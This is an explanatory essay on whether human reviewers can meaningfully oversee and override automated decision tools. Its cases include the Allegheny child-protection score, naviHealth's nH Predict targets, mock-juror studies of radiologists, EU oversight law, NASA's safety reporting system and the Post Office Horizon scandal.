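Sign-off could do harm that the study would not detect. The study counted final decisions, so a worker who asked for approval and didn't get it looks the same as one who agreed with the label or one who felt unable to ask. Every case with a displayed mandatory label also needed approval, so there was no comparison group without the rule.

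Sign-off could even make some overrides easier. It adds effort, the c in the formula, but a worker whose supervisor has agreed no longer carries the blame alone if the child later comes to harm. Sharing the blame might matter a lot in child protection, where one missed case can end a career. The effect of shared blame can't be separated from that of added effort in the Allegheny data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged whether a displayed score was mistaken by comparing it with the score the model should have given, which is itself a prediction. Some families with a mistaken score probably did need a visit because of what the caller had said.

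The researchers credit the good results to several features of the job. Workers had heard the allegation, had the access and time to look up the correct records in the county's database, and had made these decisions for years without a score. Someone hired after 2016 might do worse, but the study couldn't test that.

The county required approval only for not investigating a high-scoring family. This makes sense if a missed case of abuse is far worse than a needless investigation. But the county kept investigating about 45% of reports, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for. So besides frightening the parents, a needless investigation may mean that another family isn't investigated.

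*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with another child-protection tool, used a looser arrangement. Managers encouraged social workers to consult the tool's score but didn't require them to. A team first heard the whole allegation read aloud. Then one member, typically the supervisor, looked up the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed on a response. Nobody needed permission to depart from the score, and everyone had the chance to form a view before hearing it. One person who disagreed could block a decision, but usually had to do so in front of the supervisor who had just announced the score.

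### A target tied to the prediction

A performance target can discourage overrides even if no one ever refuses one. The best-documented case is naviHealth, which manages rehabilitation care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital by comparing her with a database of six million others. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

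For a 2023 series (available in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*), Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT obtained internal company documents that set a target for case managers, the nurses and therapists who follow patients through rehabilitation. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the software's prediction. In 2023 the company narrowed the margin to less than 1%.

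Former employees told Ross and Herman that anyone who missed the target risked discipline, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing her performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so the target wasn't the only reason.

The pressure had begun earlier. Staff said that managers asked whether employees who repeatedly tried to extend stays beyond the predicted date needed retraining. In 2021 employees complained that the company was cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician who kept overruling them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A training document included "Why would this patient be any different?" as a suggested response to a nursing home that thought it unsafe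 for a patient to leave.

The target applied to patients' combined days, so if the software allotted 100 days to ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. If one patient needed five extra days, the other nine would have to stay four fewer days in total than they were allotted. The 2023 count also included patients who quickly went back to hospital, so a patient's relapse could improve her case manager's figures.

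A total allows for differences between patients, because long and short stays can cancel out, but one person's caseload varies too much by chance for a 1% margin. As an invented example, suppose that the software predicts 17 days for each patient and is right on average, and that the days patients really need vary around this with a standard deviation of 8. A case manager with 27 patients, all of whom stayed exactly as long as they needed, would go over the 1% margin about 46% of the time. With 400 patients, she would still go over it about a third of the time. A large company might be able to use such a narrow target to check whether its predictions are right overall, but the target is very weak evidence of whether one employee's decisions were right.

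### The company's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor rewarded employees for doing so. A naviHealth spokesperson accepted that the 1% target existed, but described it as a company-wide figure and one of several measures of performance. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into the reasons for a miss and wouldn't judge anyone on that alone.

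UnitedHealth Group gives a fuller account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which it filed in a lawsuit by patients and their families. Case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve coverage, but only medical directors, who are physicians, may deny it. Coordinators refer a case to a medical director if they can't tell whether the patient qualifies. Medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help decide when to review a case.

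A coordinator formally had more authority than an Allegheny hotline worker, because she could approve further care on her own. If the former employees are right, the target discouraged her from using that authority. Both accounts could be largely true. A physician may decide every denial conscientiously, while the coordinator who assembles the file and chooses whether to argue for more days is also thinking about meeting her target.

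The evidence that naviHealth set the target is strong, since it comes from the company's own documents and the company doesn't dispute it. The evidence about the target's effect on patients is weaker, because it comes mostly from a small number of former employees, several of them anonymous, and includes no comparison between coordinators with and without the target.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The targets in the leaked documents date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't explain the start of the increase.

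The often-quoted 90% error rate for nH Predict needs even more caution. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, explains that the figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The low appeal rate matters more for the operator's threshold, because a coordinator who follows a wrong prediction will rarely hear about it if 998 of every 1,000 denials go unchallenged.

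The court has let the families pursue only their contract claims, which are based on UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and on the internal AI Review Board that oversaw nH Predict. She did not rule on whether the tool had decided anyone's coverage.

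In August 2026 the two sides in the case were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

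### Time for each case

Authority is of little use without time to exercise it. One naviHealth case manager told Ross and Herman about having 27 patients to follow, and 40 during one week. If every patient needed attention on the same day, an eight-hour day would allow about 18 minutes each for 27 patients, or 12 minutes each for 40. In that time, the case manager had to gather records, attend meetings and speak to patients or their families, and said it was impossible to do all of it properly.

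If a real check takes 20 minutes, a reviewer can do at most 24 in an eight-hour day. She can check 89% of the outputs if she receives 27 a day, 60% if she receives 40, and 24% if she receives 100. She has to approve the rest without a real check, however sceptical she is. A manager who adds cases without adding staff therefore decides how many outputs go unchecked, even if the written procedure still requires a human to review every one.

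The most extreme allegation is against another insurer, Cigna. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, patients allege that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. If the allegation is true, the doctors could only have approved a list.

Staff numbers alone don't show whether reviewers have enough time. UnitedHealth Group says it has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors, or about one director for every 16 coordinators. Whether that is enough depends on how many cases the coordinators refer. A regulator would need to know how many cases each director decides in a day and how long the director has each file open.

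*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes review as nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. It is a perspective piece and doesn't measure how errors increase with caseload. That relationship surely differs between jobs, and an organisation could measure its own by planting errors, varying the caseload for a few weeks and counting how many of them reviewers miss.

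Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend that operators in high-stakes work justify their decisions in their own words. If only overrides need a justification, overriding becomes more work, and operators will need stronger doubts about an output before they override it. If accepting an output needs one too, the extra effort is roughly equal for both choices, but operators will get through fewer cases.

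### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

Doctors also have to think about lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public acted as jurors in a hypothetical case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The researchers varied what an AI system had found on the same scan.

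| What the AI did | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the case | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors were much harsher when a machine had found the bleed, presumably because this made it look easy to find. Judging in hindsight, they saw only the correct alarm, although a radiologist may also see a great many false ones.

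AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged less severely when researchers told them how often the AI made mistakes. A hospital can apply this fairly easily by recording its tools' error rates, so that a jury can later see how reliable an alarm was at the time.

The experiment shows one part of the threshold formula for a radiologist, which is that she can expect a lot of blame if she rejects a correct alarm. To work out her threshold, we would also need to know how jurors treat a radiologist who accepts a false alarm and puts a patient through needless surgery. The experiment didn't include such a case.

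An earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), came closer to testing the effects of both accepting and rejecting advice. In it, 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which a patient came to harm. The AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Doctors advised to give standard care reduced their risk of liability by accepting the advice. Doctors advised to give nonstandard care gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

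Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, say that American experiments suggest lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Legal scholars had expected the opposite, that juries would punish doctors for following unusual advice from a machine. Tacconelli and colleagues caution that this evidence comes from a system with lay jurors, whereas in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability.

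The order of work may also affect blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the Brown researchers and their colleagues gave 282 people the same kind of case and varied how the radiologist had used the AI. Jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* presents this routine as a way for hospitals to protect their staff. It might also be better medically, since the intensive-care experiment suggested that recording their own judgement first may help doctors catch a wrong recommendation.

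However, a second reading takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist if the AI also missed the abnormality. All of these studies used invented cases and mock jurors. They also measured how jurors judge doctors, and doctors who haven't heard of the research may not change what they do.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator of an automated system who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 is arguably an example.

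David Abbink, a professor at TU Delft, applies the idea to cars in the university's article *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023). It begins with Jeremy Banner, who died in Florida in 2019 when his Tesla drove under a lorry that had turned onto the road. He had switched on Autopilot ten seconds earlier. Tesla holds that the driver is responsible at all times. Abbink argues that in many such accidents nobody could realistically have stepped in soon enough, and that we should hold people responsible only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.

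The public doesn't seem to share this view. In the Delft group's simulation studies, people still called the driver responsible even when they knew this wasn't reasonable. Telling jurors about error rates helped the radiologists in the Brown experiment, but explaining the circumstances evidently doesn't always change whom people blame.

One reply to Elish is that operators need to carry some blame. If f, the blame for letting an error through, falls to zero while needless overrides are still blamed, the threshold rises to 1, and an operator who cares only about avoiding blame will always follow the machine. Excusing people for every error they let through would make the problem worse. It would help more to stop punishing honest overrides that turn out to be needless. This reply doesn't count against Abbink's principle, which excuses only people who couldn't have acted. Under that principle,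 a reviewer who had the evidence, an hour to spare and a working override button is still accountable for not using them.

The principle is hard to apply because ability is a matter of degree, and investigators judge it after they know how things turned out. It would be fairer to decide beforehand how many seconds, what information and which powers an operator must have before she can be held responsible, and to state in writing that the organisation bears the risk when she has less.

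### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green goes further than Elish in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and finds two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing the problems. For example, an agency that wants to buy a dubious risk score can promise that a human will always make the final decision, which makes it harder for critics to object.

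Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan and could reject it.

The naviHealth lawsuit shows why Green's worry is serious. UnitedHealth's main defence is that physicians make every denial. If the court accepts this, the company may not have breached its contract, and the court might never consider whether the predictions were any good. The physicians' presence would then have protected the company legally, in the way Green describes.

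The Allegheny study is the best evidence on the other side. Hotline workers caught a good share of the software's mistakes, and De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to contradict a tool can limit the damage when it fails. The fault, a database returning zeros, also appeared after the county had started using the tool, so a review before adoption could easily have missed it. Even with such a review, someone has to monitor the tool while it is in use.

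This is a good objection to removing the human, but Green's argument doesn't require that. The Allegheny workers had independent records, time and experience, and an agency could offer these facts as evidence under his scheme. The study doesn't support an agency that can't offer such evidence, such as one whose reviewers have a few seconds for each case. The more practical difficulty is cost, because small agencies can't easily run trials of their own oversight. If the rules are too demanding, these agencies may keep using unaided judgement that is worse than the algorithm.

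### What the law requires

The EU AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the company that develops a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

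These duties don't apply yet. Most of them were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

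Authority and support are the right things to ask for, and a signature rule that made overrides impossible in practice would probably breach Article 26. But neither article mentions performance targets or penalties. An employer could give a trained reviewer full authority to override the system and then penalise her each time she used it. A regulator could argue that a reviewer who risks her job by using her authority doesn't really have it, but the text doesn't settle the question.

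Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to claim that a human took part. EU data-protection authorities responded with guidance that the involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. After that ruling, adding an employee who nearly always agrees with the score may not be enough to avoid Article 22's restrictions.

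The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar phrase. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and whoever assesses this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

American health insurance rules govern how coverage decisions are made. In 1987 a federal judge ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* that a nursing-home patient has a right to an individual assessment of her need for therapy. In 2023 Medicare's regulator told private insurers that from 2024 they must judge medical necessity on each person's circumstances and may not use an algorithm that leaves them out. California has since required a physician or another qualified clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity.

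These rules give patients grounds to contest a denial. They do much less for the clinician who argued against the denial, because an insurer could comply by having a physician assess each patient individually and still hold its case managers to a 1% target. A case manager who lost her job over that target would have to rely on general employment or whistleblower law, and probably show that her overrides were the reason.

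## Honest feedback and what organisations do with it

An override corrects one output but leaves the cause of the error in place. For the cause to be removed, the operator has to report their doubt, the report has to reach someone who can change the software, the training or the procedures, and that person has to act. Someone should also tell the operator what came of the report.

In *Staying on Top of Automation* (2024), Sebastian Daeunert, who was the safety manager of Frankfurt airport's control tower until 2021, imagines several ways the handling of operators' feedback can go wrong. In one case, operators report an error many times, decide that nobody takes them seriously, and give up. The people who are supposed to fix the error then assume that it has gone away. In another, operators find a workaround and never report the error. In a third, engineers fix the error in a way that changes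 how the system works, and nobody explains the change because it was only a small update.

Daeunert advises managers to reply regularly to people who submit reports, even if the answer is no or the repair will take a long time. This is a practitioner's judgement and he gives no data for it, but following it takes very little effort.

### How NASA handles a report

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of an accident that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its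 own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a safety reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA realised people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), has operated since April 1976. Its analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA bars them from continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

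NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends it online or by post.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that someone needs to know about, they can send out an alert. They also combine reports about the same event into one record.
3. Analysts pick out the reports that deserve detailed study, and may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
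4. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It returns the top part of the form, with the reporter's name, as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
5. After a final check, the record goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original report.

This procedure protects the reporter, but once NASA has returned her name, it can't ask her another question or tell her personally what came of her report. Instead, it responds to reporters as a group, mainly through a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports.

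### What protection a reporter gets

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two separate protections. The FAA may not ask NASA for a report or use one in an enforcement action. And if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the person or suspend her licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of competence
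- the FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

Suppose a pilot climbs through her assigned altitude because she set the autopilot wrongly, and a controller reports her. If she sent NASA a report within ten days and meets the other conditions, she keeps her licence and pays no fine. The FAA can still record a violation, and she then could not use this waiver of penalties again for five years.

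Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports on with the reporter's name attached. The FAA wrote in 2021 that, apart from these exceptions, nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA was describing a programme it sponsors, but a breach would have been hard to hide from the unions and pilots' groups that follow it.

The waiver benefits people who think they may have broken a rule. An operator who has done nothing wrong but finds a display misleading gains less from filing a report. A reporting system for automation modelled on ASRS would therefore need to give her another reason to file, such as evidence that earlier reports led to repairs.

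Most reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) no longer go to NASA first. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 ASRS reports a year. Airlines forward about 107,000 of these from their own reporting programmes, so the employer has already seen them. NASA's independence still separates the reporter from the regulator, but the airline's own rules determine how it treats her.

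### What comes out

When ASRS analysts find a hazard, they alert whoever has the authority to deal with it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or an FAA office. ASRS can't order anyone to fix it. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. Many of the other reports repeat known problems or describe ordinary slips, and those that analysts add to the database remain useful for research.

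NASA's briefing gives examples of replies to alerts from 2023. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" on its pavement so that pilots in bad weather wouldn't mistake the area for an active taxiway. An FAA office found that two charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and arranged to correct them. Charlotte airport traced a problem to a controller who had given a crew the wrong instructions. NASA chose these examples as successes, and the briefing doesn't give the share of alerts that lead to a change.

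It also credits ASRS with larger effects, including a role in the early development of crew resource management and in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. ASRS also helped change the term "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which makes it clearer that watching is a job. These claims are plausible but hard to check. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

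NASA puts the cost of processing at roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 for each of 126,000 reports, which is cheap for what the system does. When NASA invited public comments in 2025, it received 640, overwhelmingly in favour. People who like a programme are more likely to write in, so the criticism is more informative than the praise. Some commenters wanted to hear more about how reports get back into pilots' safety briefings, the same complaint Daeunert makes about silence from managers.

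### Why report counts aren't accident rates

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and an average of 8,841 in 2023. NASA wrote in April 2026 that the number now generally exceeds 10,000, although the February total in the same newsletter was lower. Flying obviously didn't become 20 times as dangerous. The number of reports depends on how many events occur and on how many of those people choose to report:

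reports = events × share reported

Suppose that 1,000 events occur in one year and staff report 20% of them, which gives 200 reports. The next year, the organisation has repaired some faults, so 600 events occur, and it has earned more trust, so staff report half of them. Reports rise by 50%, to 300, while events fall by 40%. A manager who had set a target for fewer reports would have penalised staff even though there were fewer events and they reported a larger share of them.

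Reporting figures are easy to misread. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that controllers' share of ASRS reports rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after NASA began receiving copies of reports from a new programme for controllers. The new programme explains the increase much better than a sudden decline in the quality of air traffic control would. ASRS reports also fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

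It isn't always clear why the number of safety reports has changed. AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025) covers a reporting programme for charter operators, in which monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Charter flying may have become safer, or crews may have lost interest in reporting, and the count alone doesn't show which.

The reports are also unverified. The FAA warns that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. It also says some people file reports to reduce their own culpability, though it thinks this is becoming less common. The FAA concludes that ASRS data are good for finding hazards but shouldn't generally be used to identify trends or compare how common different problems are. An employer's log of complaints about its software has the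 same limits. If three people describe the same odd output, the employer has good reason to investigate, but it can't infer from three complaints in a year that the software made three errors.

### Where just culture draws the line

The American waiver limits what a regulator does to a reporter, and European law also limits what her employer may do. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires aviation staff to report certain safety occurrences and supports voluntary reports. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of what they report, and the protection extends to other people mentioned in the report.

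The regulation makes exceptions for wilful misconduct and for cases where someone seriously disregards an obvious risk and fails profoundly in their professional duty of care, causing foreseeable damage or seriously threatening safety. Ordinary carelessness doesn't qualify, and neither does a bad decision that many competent colleagues might have made.

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft onto an occupied runway because her display has failed to update. If she had no reason to doubt the display, this is an honest mistake. If she had switched off a conflict alarm because the noise annoyed her, she is probably to blame. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as one where she knew the display sometimes lagged and used a workaround that everyone in the tower used and nobody had reported. An investigator could call this a wilful violation or a normal adaptation to a bad system.

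A common test is to ask whether an equally experienced colleague would have done the same in the operator's place. The test is useful, but it can excuse a bad habit that everyone shares, and the colleagues who answer already know how the event ended.

The employer first decides whether an error was honest, under internal rules that it must adopt after consulting staff representatives. Staff who think their employer has broken the regulation can complain to a body that each member state designates. Because the regulation leaves national criminal law in place, a prosecutor or a court may still treat a controller's error as a crime when her employer has treated it as honest.

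The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line for gross negligence matters more than where it lies. In his view, gross negligence is a label that people with authority apply to an act, usually once they know the outcome, rather than a property that investigators find in it. If a manager who bought the system also judges the operator who misused it, a careful definition of negligence won't help the operator much.

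Supporters of the line reasonably reply that without it, the protection would cover a controller who came to work drunk, and neither the public nor her colleagues would accept that for long. But this shows only that some line is necessary, which Dekker doesn't have to deny. His argument is strongest in the middle cases, where a reporter has to predict how somebody else will later describe her behaviour.

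So I think a rule's predictability matters at least as much as its generosity. Most of the American conditions are easy to check in advance, because a pilot knows whether there was an accident and whether ten days have passed. Only "inadvertent" and the exclusion for incompetence leave much room for judgement. The European standard protects more people from more powerful sanctions, but a controller may find it harder to tell whether it protects her.

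### How AI may change responsibility and reporting

Kirwan, who works for the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, expects AI to make these judgements harder. The European definition of just culture protects actions that match a person's experience and training. That raises the question of how much a controller should know about machine learning. If her employer hasn't taught her how the system fails, it will be hard to blame her for missing a failure, so some of the responsibility moves to the employer.

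Kirwan points out that investigators can blame a controller either for following an AI's advice or for rejecting it, as with other override decisions. Daeunert imagines a manager asking one operator why she followed the automation when she was trained to know better, and asking another why she didn't follow it: "That's what we installed it for!"

Certification could make this worse. If a regulator has certified an AI system as fit for purpose, people may suspect the operator first when something goes wrong. She would then be a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system that was useful because she could rely on it. Kirwan thinks worried staff will either avoid the AI or agree with it whenever the situation is unclear.

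They may also write less honest reports. A controller who admits that she thought the AI's advice might be wrong, but followed it anyway, gives a prosecutor evidence to use against her. Yet an engineer would want to know that she had doubts and what prompted them. If she leaves them out of the report, the error will look impossible to spot.

To look for other effects, Kirwan took a safety-culture questionnaire that EUROCONTROL has used with air traffic providers in 33 European states. Three experienced practitioners went through its 48 items and estimated how an "intelligent assistant" working alongside a crew might change the answers. They thought an assistant could help by raising a concern that the crew had missed, increasing the number of reports, and keeping track of how often staff had raised the same problem.

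But an assistant that records everything could also become what Kirwan calls a "snitch" for management. The practitioners thought this would most likely rule out honest teamwork, and that organisations would have to use the recordings only for safety learning. NASA destroys its original reports so that nobody can use them against the reporter. A permanent recording of every conversation in the cockpit or control room would remove much of that protection, even if the written report were destroyed.

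The three specialists also worried that people might stop feeling responsible for safety if an AI seemed to be handling it. Kirwan places the main threshold at systems that can negotiate with people and act on their own initiative, which aviation didn't yet use when he wrote in January 2024. The exercise is therefore a forecast, with no pilots or controllers answering from experience. It is a good list of things to measure when such systems arrive, but weak evidence of how often the effects it predicts will occur.

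The SCSC Newsletter's *SCSC Seminar* (2025) reports a similar mood at a London meeting of safety engineers, where the first speaker warned that there were more questions than answers. Adam Johns, who works on risk at the firm Marsh McLennan, argued that accountability is different from blame. An organisation can ask an operator to explain a decision and to help prevent a repeat without punishing her. Another speaker, Paul Traub, said that someone has to act on reports of AI problems as well as collect them.

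Participants at the meeting also asked what counts as a near miss with AI. In aviation, a near miss is often obvious because two aircraft have come too close. When a nurse rejects a bad recommendation from an AI system and carries on, nothing seems to have happened. Unless the hospital tells her that rejected recommendations are worth reporting, she will probably treat it as part of the job, and the developer will never learn about it.

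### Post Office Horizon

In the British Post Office scandal, people told the Post Office that its computer system was wrong, and the Post Office used the system's figures against them. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, most of them self-employed and running a branch under contract, entered their transactions and compared the system's balance with the cash and stock they held. Sometimes the system showed a shortfall that they couldn't explain.

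Many subpostmasters called the Post Office's helpline, asked for an investigation, or insisted that they hadn't taken any money. They couldn't override the balance Horizon showed. The Post Office generally maintained that Horizon was reliable and that the contract made them responsible for the loss. It told many callers that nobody else was having the problem. Some subpostmasters paid with their savings or borrowed money. Others signed accounts they knew didn't balance so that they could open the next day, which exposed them to charges of false accounting.

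The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought many of these cases itself, so the organisation that received subpostmasters' fault reports also sought the missing money from them, investigated them and prosecuted them. Under ASRS, by contrast, the body that receives a report cannot punish the reporter and has no money to collect from her.

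In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug in Horizon that had corrupted the accounts of dozens of branches. According to a note of the meeting, news of the bug could damage confidence in the system and affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed its data. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence in prosecutions without disclosing bugs he knew about. Convicted subpostmasters didn't learn of that advice until 2020.

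A High Court judge ruled in December 2019 that Horizon contained bugs that had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. More courage from subpostmasters would hardly have helped. Staff discussed how news of a Horizon fault might affect the Post Office's cases, whereas the specialists at Dhahran had underestimated a fault they knew about.

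### The presumption that computers work

English law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, called it impractical. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

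The rule makes sense for a speedometer, which an expert can examine. It worked badly for Horizon because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, and a subpostmaster who didn't know which fault had occurred could hardly ask for the right document. Telling callers that they were the only ones with a problem also hid the most obvious evidence for the defence, that other branches had the same trouble.

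A very reliable system can still produce a large share of the suspicious cases. In an invented example, 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That gives about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 20, the software causes about 42% of all shortfalls, even though 99.99% of accounts are free of software errors. A court that hears only the 99.99% figure will badly overestimate the chance that a subpostmaster with a shortfall is a thief.

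Ending the presumption could be expensive, because prosecutors use computer records all the time and defendants could demand proof that every phone and cash machine worked. A narrower rule could avoid much of this expense by requiring the owner of a disputed system to hand over its error logs and any similar complaints. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in early 2025.

### What the inquiry has found

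The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report on 8 July 2025. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the volume, which covers the harm people suffered and their compensation. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them. At least 59 people had contemplated suicide.

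He also found that senior Post Office employees, and some less senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Someone who knew about the errors withheld information, whereas someone who only should have known may never have received it or asked for it. An organisation would prevent the first failure mainly with duties of disclosure, and the second by collecting complaints and looking for patterns in them.

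Nigel Railton, the chair of the Post Office, apologised in 2025 and accepted that it "did not listen to postmasters". The UK government published its *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) that October. By then, 9,100 victims had received more than £1.2 billion in total, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*.

Some subpostmasters first reported a problem more than 25 years ago, but the rest of the inquiry's report was still unpublished when Williams (2026) reported on his work in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* on 8 July 2026. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* described publication even in September 2026 as very unlikely, and noted that the police were waiting for the full report before recommending any charges.

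### Keeping quiet about AI mistakes

Office workers now use AI for tasks that nobody would call safety-critical, and some of them hide its errors. IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture* reports a September 2026 survey by GoTo, a company that sells IT software:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Afraid of blame, or even dismissal, for an AI-related mistake | 83% |
| Feel an unspoken pressure to keep quiet about AI-related mistakes | 31% |
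| Reported an AI error to a leader, who told them to keep it quiet | 14% |

These figures need caution because GoTo is a vendor with an interest in how companies manage their technology, and IT Brew gives no sample size, method or question wording. The 83% combines fear of criticism with fear of losing one's job, which are very different. It also covers ordinary knowledge workers and IT leaders, who may fear different things.

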